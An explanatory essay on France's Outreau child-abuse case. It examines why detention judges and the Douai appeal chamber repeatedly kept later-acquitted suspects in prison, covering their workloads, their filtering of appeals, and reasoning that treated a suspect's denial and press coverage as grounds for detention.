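# Why detention judges and the appeal chamber did not stop the Outreau investigation, and what this means for human review of AI findings

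## The Outreau case and the judges who could have ended the detentions

The Outreau case, named after a town beside Boulogne-sur-Mer in northern France, was a criminal case about the sexual abuse of children. It ran from the first arrests in February 2001 to the last acquittals in December 2005. Seventeen adults stood trial in 2004. Ten were convicted, and four of them accepted their convictions. The other six appealed and were acquitted in 2005, bringing the total acquitted to thirteen. Twelve of the thirteen had spent time in prison awaiting a verdict. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (Houillon, 2006), the report of the parliamentary inquiry, puts their combined detention at nearly twenty-six years. Another suspect, François Mourmand, died in prison on 9 June 2002 after fourteen months of detention without trial.

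### From one family to a supposed network

The case began with real abuse. Thierry Delay and Myriam Badaoui lived with their sons on the Tour du Renard, a public housing estate in Outreau, and social workers had been monitoring the family since 1992. In February 2000 a children's judge placed the three youngest boys with foster families after Badaoui complained that her husband was violent towards them. The eldest was already in care. Late that year the boys began to tell their foster carers that their parents had sexually abused them, and then said that other adults had taken part. Many of the names they gave seemed to match people in their building.

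Police arrested the couple on 20 February 2001 and found more than 300 video cassettes in the flat, 163 of them pornographic. Two days later the couple came before Fabrice Burgaud, the investigating judge (*juge d'instruction*). In France, this magistrate leads the inquiry into a serious crime and must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. Badaoui admitted abusing her children, while Delay denied everything. Both went to prison that day, and Burgaud began to build the written case file that every later judge in the affair relied on.

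Badaoui then accused neighbours, and later people with no obvious tie to the estate. Two other adults who confessed, Aurélie Grenon and David Delplanque, mostly backed her up. In mid-November 2001 police arrested six more people, including a bailiff and his wife, a priest and a taxi driver. The local newspaper, *La Voix du Nord*, announced the break-up of a Franco-Belgian paedophile ring. Badaoui came to describe one of the six, Daniel Legrand, as its head. His son, also called Daniel and also in prison, then claimed that a little Belgian girl had been murdered. Investigators dug up the estate's allotments in search of her body and found nothing, and the son withdrew his claim at the end of February 2002.

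Houillon found that the search for physical evidence produced only the objects from the Delay flat and some hospital records of the Delay boys. The rest of Burgaud's evidence was statements from the children and from a handful of adults who were themselves suspects. Physical proof is often missing in sexual abuse cases, as Houillon grants, so its absence did not clear anybody, but it made the case depend heavily on how Burgaud tested the statements against one another. In fourteen of the seventeen confrontations in the file, he brought several suspects together in one room. Badaoui normally spoke first, and Grenon and Delplanque then agreed with her, often in vaguer terms.

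### Who could order, refuse or end a detention

The first official in the chain was the prosecutor, who at Boulogne was Gérald Lesigne. He could open a judicial investigation, and at each later step he made written or oral requests to the judges, known as the prosecutor's submissions. He could not jail a suspect himself, but he could appeal when a judge let one go.

Until the end of 2000, the investigating judge signed the detention order. The law of 15 June 2000 gave that power to a new magistrate, the detention judge (*juge des libertés et de la détention*), from 1 January 2001, less than eight weeks before the Delays went to prison. At Boulogne, Maurice Marlière made most of the detention decisions in the case, and his colleague Jocelyne Rubantel made some. The idea behind the reform was called the "double look" (*double regard*). Élisabeth Guigou, the justice minister who introduced the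 bill, wanted a judge who had not run the investigation, and so had no stake in it, to examine rigorously whether prison was necessary.

The law deliberately made it harder to jail a person under investigation than to leave them free. A person under investigation is someone the investigating judge has formally named as a suspect but whom the law still presumes innocent. Two judges had to agree to the detention. The investigating judge had to send a reasoned request, and the detention judge had to grant it after a short hearing. If either judge refused, the suspect normally stayed out of prison. The investigating judge alone could also order judicial supervision, which means release under conditions such as a ban on meeting named people.

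In the most serious cases a detention ran for a year, and the detention judge could then extend it by up to six months at a time if the investigating judge asked. A detained person could also request release at any moment. The investigating judge passed the request to the prosecutor for his submissions, then had five days to free the person or forward the request, with his opinion, to the detention judge. The detention judge had three working days to rule. So at each of these points, also, two judges had to agree to keep somebody in prison, while in principle either could release them. The government had told parliament that this would limit detention to cases of strict and evident necessity.

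Early in the case, the rule worked as its drafters had intended. On 14 August 2001, the detention judge released Aurélie Grenon against Burgaud's opinion. The prosecutor appealed, but the appeal chamber upheld the release on 12 September. Grenon had confessed and was one of the four people in the case who were guilty.

The design had a gap, though, because the detention judge could not free anyone on his own initiative. He had to wait for an extension to fall due or for the prisoner to request release, and some prisoners rarely did. Franck Lavier, whom the Paris court acquitted in 2005, filed one request in the twenty-one months he spent in prison before the investigation closed.

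The appeal chamber (*chambre de l'instruction*) was a panel of three judges at the court of appeal in Douai, and it had a very heavy caseload. While the investigation was open, it heard appeals against the decisions of the two judges at Boulogne, the investigating judge and the detention judge. Once the investigation had closed, release requests went straight to the chamber, bypassing the judges at Boulogne. The chamber also ruled on whether the suspects should stand trial.

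A detainee who lost at Douai could appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest ordinary court, which checks whether lower courts have applied the law properly but does not re-examine the facts. Pierre Martel, the taxi driver, did so after the appeal chamber refused to free him in November 2003. His lawyers argued that the chamber had relied on general considerations and cited nothing specific to his case. The Cour de cassation held that the chamber's reasons met the requirements of the code of criminal procedure, and Martel stayed in prison.

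The assize court (*cour d'assises*), in which judges and jurors together try the most serious crimes, came last. It could convict or acquit the accused, and it could release them during the trial.

### The case by date

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2001 | Delay and Badaoui appear before Burgaud and go to prison |
| 14 August 2001 | The detention judge releases Grenon |
| Mid-November 2001 | Police arrest six more people; the press reports a paedophile ring |
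| 9 June 2002 | François Mourmand dies in prison |
| 7 August 2002 | The investigating judge gives notice that the investigation is complete |
| 3 September 2002 | Cyril Lacombe takes over from Burgaud as investigating judge |
| 13 March 2003 | Lacombe signs the order that closes the investigation and indicts the suspects |
| 1 July 2003 | The appeal chamber refers seventeen people to the assize court |
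| 15 October 2003 | The Cour de cassation rejects the challenge to that referral |
| 4 May 2004 | The trial opens at Saint-Omer |
| 2 July 2004 | The Saint-Omer court convicts ten people and acquits seven |
| 1 December 2005 | The assize court in Paris acquits the six who had appealed |

Only four convictions stood, those of Delay (twenty years), Badaoui (fifteen), Delplanque (six) and Grenon (four). The case against the others collapsed in open court after two of the four withdrew their accusations.

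### The two official reports

Much of what the public knows about the reviewing judges comes from two inquiries. Dominique Perben, then justice minister, set up the first on 3 July 2004, the day after the Saint-Omer verdict. Jean-Olivier Viout, chief prosecutor at the court of appeal in Lyon, chaired a working group made up mostly of magistrates, along with two defence lawyers, a senior police officer and three psychiatric and psychological experts. Their findings appeared in February 2005 as the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport du groupe de travail chargé de tirer les enseignements du traitement* (2005).

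The group studied documents from the case file and heard practitioners from across France between July and December 2004. It decided not to take evidence from the magistrates and lawyers who had worked on the case. It explained that it was not a disciplinary body and that, with the appeal of the six still pending, it did not want to compete with the court that would rehear the evidence. This was reasonable, but it means that the Ministère de la Justice report, though useful on how detention review worked in France generally, does not include the Outreau judges' own explanations of their decisions.

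On 7 December 2005, six days after the Paris acquittals, the National Assembly voted unanimously to set up a commission of inquiry of thirty deputies. The Socialist André Vallini chaired it, and Philippe Houillon, of the governing centre-right UMP, was its rapporteur. The commission heard 221 people over more than 200 hours, including the acquitted, their lawyers, Burgaud, Lacombe, both detention judges and members of the appeal chamber. Houillon also had the complete case file, twenty-eight volumes with more than 6,800 numbered items, and could question the judges about documents they had handled. According to the Assembly's own review of its year, *Bilan de session 2005/2006*, the commission's members unanimously backed all eighty of its reform proposals.

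This makes Houillon's report much the richer source, but it should be read with some care. Everyone who testified already knew how the case had ended. Witnesses spoke under oath, but the magistrates among them also faced a separate administrative inquiry that could lead to disciplinary action, which gave them a strong reason to present their work favorably. They could also invoke the secrecy of deliberations, so the commission could not make members of the appeal chamber reveal what they had said to one another before ruling. The rulings and dates are the most reliable part of the report because they do not depend on anyone's memory.

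### How long the detentions lasted

Thierry Dausque spent 39 months in prison before his acquittal, the longest of any of the thirteen, and Franck Lavier spent 37. Five others spent more than two and a half years there: Sandrine Lavier, Pierre Martel, the priest Dominique Wiel and the two Daniel Legrands. David Brunet served over two years, the bailiff Alain Marécaux 23 months and Roselyne Godard 16. Only Odile Marécaux, with seven months, and Christian Godard, with three, got out within a year. The thirteenth, Karine Duchochois, never went to prison and waited for her trial under judicial supervision. For comparison, people whom French courts convicted of the most serious crimes in those years had spent about two years in pre-trial detention on average. (The justice ministry had no matching figure for people who were acquitted.)

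Much of this time passed after the investigators had finished. The trial opened twenty-one months after the notice of August 2002, and eight of the thirteen were in prison throughout. The delay was lawful, but Houillon observes that almost nothing new entered the case file after Burgaud handed it to Lacombe in September 2002, so the judges who kept renewing these detentions saw more or less the same material each time.

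The judges had many chances to review the detentions. The defendants who were later acquitted, together with Mourmand, filed 323 release requests, 158 before the indictment order of March 2003 and 165 after it. (Houillon also gives a total of 363, which does not match his breakdown.) Wiel alone filed 129 of the later requests, all of which failed. The judges also ruled on the original detentions, the extensions, all of which the detention judge granted, and the appeals.

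Four of the twelve were released before the trial. The detention judge freed Christian Godard in May 2002. The appeal chamber freed Odile Marécaux that June, Roselyne Godard in August, and Alain Marécaux, by then dangerously ill, in October 2003. (Houillon gives March 2003 for him in one place, but the chamber was still refusing to release him that August.) The other eight stayed in prison until May 2004, when the assize court released them in the middle of their trial. A single judge at Boulogne could have released any of them during the investigation, and the appeal chamber at Douai could have done so afterwards.

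## What the appeal chamber at Douai saw and decided

Until the indictment order of March 2003, the appeal chamber reviewed the decisions of the judges at Boulogne. After the order, it ruled directly on release requests. By then it had been hearing detention appeals in the case for almost two years, so it was largely reconsidering its own refusals.

### What the chamber could do

The chamber could also correct the investigation, which no detention judge could do. The documents published with the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2010* (2010), a later ruling by France's constitutional court, reproduce the relevant articles of the code of criminal procedure. In any case before it, the chamber may order whatever further investigation it considers useful, even if nobody has asked. One of its own judges can do the work, or it can delegate an investigating judge. It can also release a person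 under investigation on its own initiative, once it has heard the prosecution. (The documents give the article with these two general powers only in its wording of March 2004, eight months after the chamber sent the case to trial. The companion article on who conducts the chamber's extra investigations had been in force since January 2001, so that power at least existed throughout.)

It was harder for the chamber to take over the whole investigation. After a ruling on detention, the prosecutor general, who headed the prosecution service at the court of appeal, sent the file straight back to the investigating judge. But if the chamber overturned another of the judge's orders, such as a refusal to hear a witness, it could take over the case or pass it to a different judge. A defence lawyer who wanted the chamber to examine Burgaud's methods closely therefore had good reason to appeal against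 those refusals as well as detention.

The president of the chamber also had to oversee the investigating judges of the whole region. Twice a year, their clerks sent him a summary of the open cases and the steps taken in each. The Ministère de la Justice report found that a great many presidents could not do this oversight in any depth, or delegate it to a colleague, because their chambers had too many cases. That finding was about France in general, but Douai was one of the busier chambers.

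### The president's filter

A suspect's lawyer could ask the investigating judge for a step such as a confrontation or a second expert opinion, and could appeal if the judge refused. The appeal went first to the chamber's president, who could decide alone that his colleagues would not hear it. Nobody could challenge that decision. At Douai the president was Didier Beauvais, who spent eight years in the chamber.

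The Outreau lawyers made eleven appeals of this kind, covering twenty-seven separate steps. According to Houillon, the president kept six of the eleven from the full chamber. In three of the six, he held that the request was inadmissible, so he did not need to judge whether the step would have been useful. In the other three, he agreed with the investigating judge on the merits:

- On 21 March 2002, he stopped a request for a confrontation between Sandrine Lavier and the Delay children.
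- On 7 May 2002, he stopped a request for a confrontation between Alain Marécaux and the younger Daniel Legrand.
- On 31 October 2002, he stopped Karine Duchochois's request for a second psychological assessment.

Beauvais told the commission that he had used the filter only for inadmissible requests, to avoid cluttering the chamber, except once, when he decided not to confront the children with the suspects. The orders in the file show two more exceptions. His reason in the children's case was arguable, and Houillon accepts that a judge might want to spare them, but they later had to face the accused at the Saint-Omer trial, in conditions that protected them no better. It is harder to see why he refused to let the chamber consider a confrontation between two adults. About ten weeks before that refusal, the younger Legrand had withdrawn his story about a murdered Belgian girl.

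Frank Berton, one of the defence lawyers, complained that the filter left these requests in the hands of two men, the investigating judge and the president. He thought it also encouraged the investigating judge to believe that he was running the case well. The count only partly supports him, since five of the eleven appeals got past the president. But the president had very little before him that might have changed his mind. The Ministère de la Justice working group pointed out that the only prosecutor's opinion in the papers at this stage was the local prosecutor's. The prosecutor general, who might have seen the matter differently, would not learn of an appeal that the president stopped. Each time the president stopped an appeal, the chamber also lost one way it might have taken over the investigation, because it could not overturn an order it never considered.

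### Two days to read the file

Beauvais told the commission that his chamber delivered more than 2,600 rulings a year in the Outreau years. He had four colleagues, one of whom spent half the time in another chamber. They sat three times a week, from nine in the morning until two or three in the afternoon, with about twenty-five cases on the list. That left twelve to fourteen minutes for each case, though the judges deliberated separately.

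He compared Douai with Versailles, where two presidents and four full-time judges produced about 2,000 rulings a year. By his figures, Versailles had about 330 rulings per judge and Douai had nearly 580. But Viout told the same commission that three judges at Lyon had delivered 1,741 rulings in a year, also about 580 each. So Douai was certainly overloaded, but perhaps not unusually so.

About two thirds of the chamber's cases concerned detention, and parliament had set short deadlines for these. If a prisoner appealed against the original detention order, the chamber had to rule within ten days, or fifteen if he asked to appear in person. For appeals against an extension or a refusal of release, it had fifteen days, or twenty if he asked to appear. The deadlines were meant to keep prisoners from waiting months in jail for a ruling, but they also gave the judges the least time to read when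 the appeal was against the original decision to jail someone.

The judges spent very little of that time reading. The list for a hearing became final five or six days beforehand at best. Some files arrived even later, and staff had to keep sending reminders to the eleven courts in the region. The files then went to the chamber's members in roughly equal shares. Each judge had two or three days, at best, to read about eight files and write a report on each for the others, covering the facts, the procedure, the suspect's personality, the defence brief and the prosecutor's submissions. In those same days, the judge also had to sit in another hearing and finish writing the rulings from the previous one.

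Beauvais used the Marécaux couple as his example. They appealed against their detention without asking to appear, so the chamber had ten days to rule. The file already ran to seven or eight volumes, and he had it for about 48 hours because the prosecutor general's office needed it too. Odile Marécaux's lawyer needed it at the same time, so the two men passed volumes to each other in a shared office while Beauvais wrote his report and the lawyer wrote his brief. Beauvais added that, fortunately, the chamber had seen the file before.

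Two days may be enough to learn what a suspect's accusers have said, but it is much less likely to be enough to notice that they contradicted themselves, or that they agreed only after hearing one another in the same room. There was so little physical evidence that this was the main thing to check.

The other two judges on a panel depended heavily on the colleague who had written the report. Aude Lefebvre, who sat in the chamber, said that several judges looked at the file together when possible, which suggests that often only one did. Antoine Deguines, a defence lawyer, claimed that the chamber drafted its rulings before the hearing, and that when the judges then decided the other way, the reasons did not fit the result. His allegation does not prove that the judges had made up their minds in advance. But Beauvais said that the chamber had to rule on the day of the hearing or within a day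 or two, and with some twenty-five cases on the list, it is hard to see how the judges could have written everything afterwards.

### The hearing

A defence lawyer could file a written brief, which the detention judge's procedure did not provide for, and then speak at the hearing. However, the code allowed only "summary observations" (*observations sommaires*), not a full speech. Philippe Lescène, who represented Sandrine Lavier, told the commission that judges quickly interrupted lawyers who went beyond this. Thierry Marembert, another lawyer, thought appeal chambers in general looked only for obvious mistakes, because they felt the investigating judge had already weighed the evidence on both sides.

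A prisoner could ask to appear in person, but after a refusal of release he lost this right if he had already appeared in the previous four months. Pierre Martel recalled that when the president first asked him what he had to say, he protested his innocence, full of hope that the appeal judges would see what the investigating judge had missed. He came to believe that they only wanted to know whether he offered enough guarantees for release and were not there to examine the substance of the case.

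The hearings were private unless the suspect or his lawyer asked for a public one. The chamber could refuse if publicity would hamper the investigation, harm somebody's dignity or damage a third party's interests. Nobody asked during the investigation. Alain Marécaux asked twice after it had closed, and the chamber agreed both times, noting in September 2003 that there was no longer an investigation to hamper. Beauvais stressed that the lawyers had hardly ever asked, which was a fair criticism. The chamber might well have refused requests made while the investigation was open, but the lawyers made none, so no journalist or member of the public could see how briefly the judges dealt with each case.

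Beauvais also complained that, in all the release requests and appeals, the prosecution had never asked the chamber to free anybody. But Houillon states that Alain Marécaux left prison at the request of the prosecutor general's office, after alarming medical reports. Beauvais may not have had this October 2003 release in mind, since he was talking about the prosecution's role while an investigation is open.

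If he was right about the investigation itself, no prosecutor supported any release the chamber ordered in those years. His complaint is still a little odd as an excuse, because the decision was the judges' to make and they could release someone without the prosecutor's agreement.

### Who asked, and who had a lawyer

The chamber could review a detention only if the matter reached it, which depended almost entirely on the prisoner and his lawyer. During the investigation, the prisoners appealed 37% of the decisions that went against them, so the chamber never saw most of the decisions made by the judges at Boulogne. Lawyers filed a brief in only a little over half of the detention appeals that reached Douai.

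These averages hide very large differences between the prisoners, as Houillon's figures show:

| Prisoner | Appeals to the chamber during the investigation | Requests to the chamber between indictment and trial |
|---|---|---|
| Alain Marécaux | Against almost every decision, nearly always with a brief | 11, all with a lawyer's support |
| Pierre Martel | Nearly always with a lawyer and a brief | Nearly all with a lawyer's support |
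| Dominique Wiel | Not stated | 129, of which 2 had a lawyer's support |
| Daniel Legrand (son) | 3 appearances, no brief | 12, none with a lawyer's support |
| François Mourmand | 8 hearings without a lawyer, 1 brief | Died in June 2002 |
| Thierry Dausque | 1 appeal | None |
| David Brunet | Not stated | None |
| Franck Lavier | None | None |
| Daniel Legrand (father) | None | None |

On these figures, Franck Lavier and the elder Daniel Legrand never appealed or applied to the chamber before the trial, although both spent more than two and a half years in prison. Dausque brought his detention before the chamber once, and he told the commission how alone he had felt without effective help from a lawyer. The chamber was hardly ever asked to examine these men's detention, so it should not be counted among the judges who repeatedly examined and approved it.

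Wiel, by contrast, applied to the chamber more than twice a week on average between the indictment order and the trial. His lawyer supported two of the 129 requests. Including the younger Legrand's twelve, at least 139 of the 163 requests that reached the chamber in this period came without a lawyer's support. The judges were ruling repeatedly on the same man with almost the same papers, and they are unlikely to have reviewed the file afresh each time. Houillon sympathises with prisoners who applied this often, and argues that they would not have needed to if they had been sure of a genuine review at regular intervals.

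The 323 requests that the judges received before and after the indictment order represent less scrutiny than the total suggests. One prisoner accounts for about 40% of them, and several of the people who spent longest in prison account for almost none.

### How often the chamber disagreed

Éric Dupond-Moretti, a defence lawyer in the case, called the appeal chamber "a chamber of confirmation". To test this, Houillon asked the justice ministry how often such chambers confirmed the decisions before them. The ministry did not know, and nobody had recorded how many detention rulings favoured the prisoner. It did report that French appeal chambers gave 34,888 rulings in 2004, of which 21,724 (62%) concerned detention. At Douai the share was 74% (1,970 of 2,679).

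He therefore counted the chamber's detention rulings for seven of the Outreau suspects himself. Between 7 May 2001 and 1 April 2003, the chamber made 67 such rulings, and in 60 of them (about 90%) it confirmed what the judges at Boulogne had decided. Several members of the chamber had told the commission that they did not see confirming as their job, and he thinks the count refutes this.

The figure is useful but limited. One of the seven suspects was Myriam Badaoui, who had confessed and was guilty, so keeping her in prison was not a mistake. The seven do not include Odile Marécaux, whom the chamber released. Confirming a decision did not always mean refusing release, as Aurélie Grenon's case shows. Without a national rate, we cannot tell whether Douai was stricter than other chambers.

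Between March 2003 and the trial, the prisoners made 163 direct requests for release. The only applicant who got out was Alain Marécaux, whose life was in danger, so at most one request succeeded. The chamber was the first to decide each request, rather than confirming someone else's decision, and it had the whole of the finished investigation in front of it.

The chamber sometimes disagreed with the prosecution or the judges at Boulogne. It freed Odile Marécaux and then, in August 2002, Roselyne Godard, whose release it had refused in April. A lawyer had made observations on Godard's behalf both times. The August order required her to live with her brother, and in April the chamber had not checked whether he could take her in.

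Houillon attributes the change largely to different judges sitting. This may be part of the explanation, but one case is weak evidence, and other things had changed too. Burgaud had given notice six days earlier that the investigation was complete, so there was less reason to fear that she would interfere with it. The episode does show that the chamber could have asked a simple practical question in April and did not. But offering an address did not always help. In February 2003, the chamber kept Wiel in prison although his sister was willing to house him near Paris, well away from Boulogne.

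On 25 October 2002, the chamber overruled the investigating judge by allowing a defence appeal and ordering that new documents be added to the file, among them a medical certificate from January 1999 for one of the Delay boys. Lacombe therefore had to give a second notice, in January 2003, that the investigation was complete. In March the prosecutor sent in his December final submissions again with one sentence changed, because he saw nothing new in the case. The successful appeal made almost no difference to the accusation and probably lengthened the wait for those in prison.

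None of these decisions led the chamber to question the case as a whole. Each release concerned one person's circumstances, such as Alain Marécaux's health, so the judges could grant it without deciding whether Badaoui and the other accusers were telling the truth.

### The decision to send the case to trial

That question was much harder to avoid in the summer of 2003, when the chamber had to decide who should stand trial. Such rulings are rare, making up 460 of the 34,888 that French appeal chambers gave in 2004. The chamber had to look at the evidence against each suspect, though it did not have to decide whether they were guilty. It also had nearly four weeks between its public hearing on 4 June and its ruling on 1 July, whereas in an ordinary detention case it had a day or two.

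At this point the chamber could have ordered further investigation, such as separate confrontations between each suspect and each accuser. Burgaud had mostly brought the accusers together for confrontations, and the Ministère de la Justice working group later stressed that a group confrontation is no substitute for individual ones. The chamber ordered no further investigation and referred seventeen people to the assize court.

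Dupond-Moretti thought this was typical. He told the commission that in borderline cases, appeal chambers preferred to send people to the assizes and let the jury decide. That approach has some merit, because the jury would hear the witnesses in person and the chamber had only the file. But in this case most of the suspects were in prison, and the referral allowed the authorities to keep them there for up to another year before the trial, or longer in exceptional circumstances.

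The referral became final when the Cour de cassation rejected the defendants' challenge in October 2003. Until the trial opened, the chamber kept refusing the release requests that reached it.

The Saint-Omer verdict sent Franck Lavier and Dominique Wiel back to prison. Both men appealed and asked the chamber to free them until the second trial, which it did on 22 July 2004. The chamber had refused every request Wiel made before the first trial, when no court had convicted him. Lavier had never applied to it before.

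## How the written reasons turned denial into a ground for detention

Each time a judge jailed a suspect, extended a detention or refused a release, he had to give written reasons, and article 144 of the code of criminal procedure limited the reasons he could use. Houillon reproduces the article in his report for the Assemblée nationale. At the time of the case, judges could use detention only if it was the sole means of doing at least one of these things:

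- preserving physical evidence, or preventing pressure on witnesses and victims or collusion between suspects and their accomplices;
- protecting the suspect, keeping him available to the courts, ending the offence or preventing a repeat of it;
- ending an exceptional and persistent disturbance of public order caused by the gravity of the offence, its circumstances or the harm it did.

Most of these grounds are predictions about what would happen if the suspect went free. The list does not include the strength of the evidence or a refusal to confess. The judge also had to explain why judicial supervision would not be enough. When he extended a detention, French case law did not let him simply repeat the original reasons, because the situation might have changed. After a year, he had to explain why the investigation needed to continue and roughly when it would end.

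The judges and prosecutors in the Outreau case relied mainly on pressure and collusion, the risk of flight, and public order to justify detention. To support the first two grounds, they often pointed out that the suspect denied the accusations. Nobody relied on the need to preserve physical evidence, since there was hardly any.

### The suspect's "system of defence"

They usually put this indirectly. They wrote of the suspect's "view of the facts" (*regard porté sur les faits*) or "system of defence" (*système de défense*), and Houillon takes both phrases to mean a refusal to confess. He quotes these examples, among others:

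| Date | Detainee | Author | Use of the denial | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2002 | Roselyne Godard | Appeal chamber | Risk of pressure and collusion | Stayed in prison until August |
| 4 June 2002 | François Mourmand | Detention judge | Risk of flight, together with the heavy sentence he faced | Died in prison five days later |
| 24 July 2002 | Roselyne Godard | Detention judge | Risk of flight, together with the sentence | The appeal chamber freed her on 13 August |
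| 7 August 2002 | One of the two Daniel Legrands | Detention judge | Risk of flight, together with the sentence | Both men stayed in prison until May 2004 |
| 21 October 2002 | Dominique Wiel | Prosecutor | Risk of pressure and collusion | Stayed in prison until May 2004 |
| 28 November 2003 | Pierre Martel | Appeal chamber | Risk of pressure on foster carers and social services | Stayed in prison until May 2004 |

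In the July order on Godard, the detention judge added that it was essential to keep her available to the investigating judge. Two weeks later, Burgaud gave notice that his investigation was complete. The order on Legrand is dated the same day as that notice.

The reasoning in these texts goes in a circle:

1. Other people accuse the suspect, and the judge considers the accusations serious.
2. The suspect denies them.
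3. Because the judge already considers the accusations serious, he treats the denial as a tactic and does not ask whether it might be true.
4. He infers that someone who uses this tactic and faces a long sentence may flee or put pressure on witnesses.
5. He concludes that judicial supervision is too weak to prevent this, and the suspect stays in prison.
6. At the next review the suspect still denies the accusations, so the same reasons apply again.

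The prosecutor stated the third step almost in full in his October submissions on Wiel, where he wrote that Wiel persisted in contesting his guilt despite the precise nature of the charges. But nearly all innocent people deny a crime like this, and some guilty people confess, so a denial is, if anything, slight evidence of innocence.

A better argument for detaining suspects who deny the charges is that, when a case depends on testimony, they have more to gain from changing it than suspects who have confessed. Houillon accepts that pressure on witnesses is a real danger in many cases. But denial is a much weaker reason to fear flight because, as he points out, a guilty person who has confessed may be just as tempted to run.

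An innocent person also had almost no way to remove this ground. A suspect can answer an ordinary doubt about whether he will flee by offering an address, a job or a surety, but if the doubt comes from his denial, he can answer it directly only by confessing.

### Grenon, who confessed, and Legrand, who denied

Aurélie Grenon faced the same accusations as the others and had admitted them. When the detention judge freed her in August 2001, he found that neither the needs of the investigation nor security still justified her detention, and he did not mention the heavy sentence she faced. The appeal chamber upheld the release and put her admission first among its reasons. It added that she had been twenty at the time of the acts, had no convictions and was living with her parents, away from the residents of the estate. A psychiatrist had ruled out a risk of reoffending.

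The younger Daniel Legrand was close to her in age and had no convictions either. He had never lived on the Tour du Renard, so going home would not have brought him near its residents. Houillon concludes that the only real difference between them at the outset was that Legrand denied taking part.

This comparison probably makes the two cases look a little more alike than they were. Grenon had a favourable psychiatric report and appeared before the judges when the press had not yet taken up the case. Legrand was the son of the ring's supposed head. But the main evidence that denial mattered is in the judges' written reasons, and the comparison only has to show what difference denial could make.

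The chamber also noted that the psychiatrist had found Grenon easily influenced, and it counted this in her favour. A year later, the prosecutor argued that Wiel should stay in prison because the child victims were easily influenced. Neither the chamber nor the prosecutor considered in these passages what this might mean for the accusations, although Grenon and the children were among the accusers.

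Some of the acquitted told the commission they had heard Grenon's release cited as a reason to confess. Thierry Dausque and Pierre Martel also accused Burgaud of threatening them with twenty years in prison. Dausque said the judge told him he had better talk.

In January 2002, after Grenon's release, Legrand sent Burgaud a letter with an invented story about the murder of a Belgian girl. He soon told Burgaud that he had made it up because he wanted to get out of prison as Grenon had, and because he wanted to expose Badaoui as a liar by outdoing her stories. When Burgaud read her the letter, Badaoui confirmed the murder, which had never happened. Her confirmation should have made the judges doubt her other accusations, but the letter mainly made the case look larger, and Legrand stayed in prison.

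According to Houillon, the authorities seem to have used detention to obtain confessions. A prosecutor in the unrelated Clearstream affair made the same point in June 2006, when he opposed a detention because it would have been a "pressure detention" (*détention-pression*) of the kind people had criticised in Outreau. Zimmermann quoted the prosecutor's remark in *Question écrite n° 98094* (2006), a written question to the justice minister, and asked whether judges who used detention this way should face sanctions. The minister replied that a judge could face discipline for deciding on grounds other than those the law required, if those other grounds were established or obvious.

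That would be hard to prove from the Outreau orders, because the judges cited only the lawful grounds. A judge who wanted a confession could have signed the same text as one who feared that the suspect would flee.

### Karine Duchochois and others who denied but went free

Denial did not always lead to prison. Karine Duchochois denied the accusations, but the detention judge refused Burgaud's request to jail her. Her judicial supervision began on 18 February 2002.

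Véronique Carré, a deputy prosecutor for juvenile cases who was in charge of the file at the time, had opposed the detention. According to Houillon, this was the only disagreement between the prosecution and Burgaud during the investigation. So the detention judge, unusually, had two official opinions to choose between. The case shows that a judge could look at a denial and still find supervision sufficient, though one case is not enough to establish that Carré's opposition decided the matter.

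Marlière later freed Christian Godard, who also denied the accusations. Marlière told the commission that factual points in a defence brief of about twenty pages had persuaded him. The appeal chamber freed Odile Marécaux and Roselyne Godard despite their denials.

All four stood trial. They are a small group, and the judges presumably released the people they considered least risky. But their cases are the only direct test of the prediction that people who denied the accusations would flee, and it was wrong in all four.

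### Threats without names

When the judges refused to release suspects who were later acquitted, they did not specify whom each suspect might contact or why a ban on meeting that person would fail. A lawyer who doesn't know which witness the judge has in mind can hardly rebut the claim that his client will pressure that witness.

In April 2002, for instance, the appeal chamber refused to free Roselyne Godard, who sold bread on the estate, because she might put pressure on the children or collude with members of a large paedophile ring. But the children were living with foster families, closely watched by social services, and most members of the supposed ring, including her own husband, were in prison. Grenon and Duchochois were free, but a judge could have forbidden Godard to contact them.

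In November 2003, the chamber was more specific about Pierre Martel. It feared that he would put pressure on the foster carers and social services who had reported the abuse. It did not explain why a taxi driver who had never dealt with these services would do so, or who in the services felt threatened. Houillon points out that such broad categories also made supervision, the alternative to prison, look useless. A judge can ban contact with a named person more easily than with "social services".

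### Press coverage as a disturbance of public order

A suspect had just as little power to remove the ground of public order, which did not depend on denial. Parliament had not defined the term, and Houillon admits that Parliament could hardly blame the judges for using it freely. In Outreau, the judges repeatedly connected public order with press coverage.

When the detention judge extended Franck Lavier's detention on 3 May 2002, he treated a structured paedophile ring as an established fact. He wrote that its exposure had disturbed public order and that excessive media attention had made the disturbance worse. Ten weeks later, François-Xavier Masson, the police commissioner who directed the inquiry, reported that his investigators had been unable to confirm the Belgian theory or find a structured network. He thought the truth was probably "much simpler and much more sordid".

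Similar wording also appeared in the reasons for detaining different prisoners. On 4 June 2002, the detention judge refused to free Mourmand on the ground that the *déballage médiatique*, roughly the media circus, had aggravated an exceptional disturbance of public order. In February 2003, Lacombe used almost the same sentence when he asked to extend Dausque's detention. The sentence did not depend on either man's circumstances, which were different.

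This ground was unfair in an obvious way, since a prisoner in a case that journalists ignored would have had a better chance of release. The judges had freed Grenon before the press arrived, and then cited the coverage against people who said they were innocent. There was also a second circle here. The November 2001 arrests had led the press to announce a ring, and the judges then used the publicity to justify keeping people in prison. (The current wording of article 144, which French Business Law reproduces, no longer lets judges rely on media coverage alone.)

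### One text under several signatures

On 21 October 2002, near the end of Dominique Wiel's first year in prison, the prosecutor asked to extend his detention. He argued that only detention could prevent pressure and collusion, because Wiel persisted in his denial and the victims were very young. Two days later, Lacombe copied this passage word for word into his own request to the detention judge.

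The hearing took place on 8 November. The official record of such a hearing was usually four or five lines of standard wording, but this one also included Wiel's statement, "I am innocent." By the prosecutor's logic, his denial was one more reason to keep him in prison. Marlière believed that the law barred him from discussing the facts with a suspect, so he could not properly explore the statement. He extended Wiel's detention by six months.

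On 10 March 2003, Marlière refused to release Wiel in an order that began with the same two grounds, pressure and collusion. The prosecutor had sent in his final submissions four days before the order, and Lacombe closed the investigation three days after it. Some risk of pressure may have remained, because the witnesses would have to speak again at the trial. But the wording had hardly changed, even though this was a different risk from that of a suspect interfering with an unfinished investigation.

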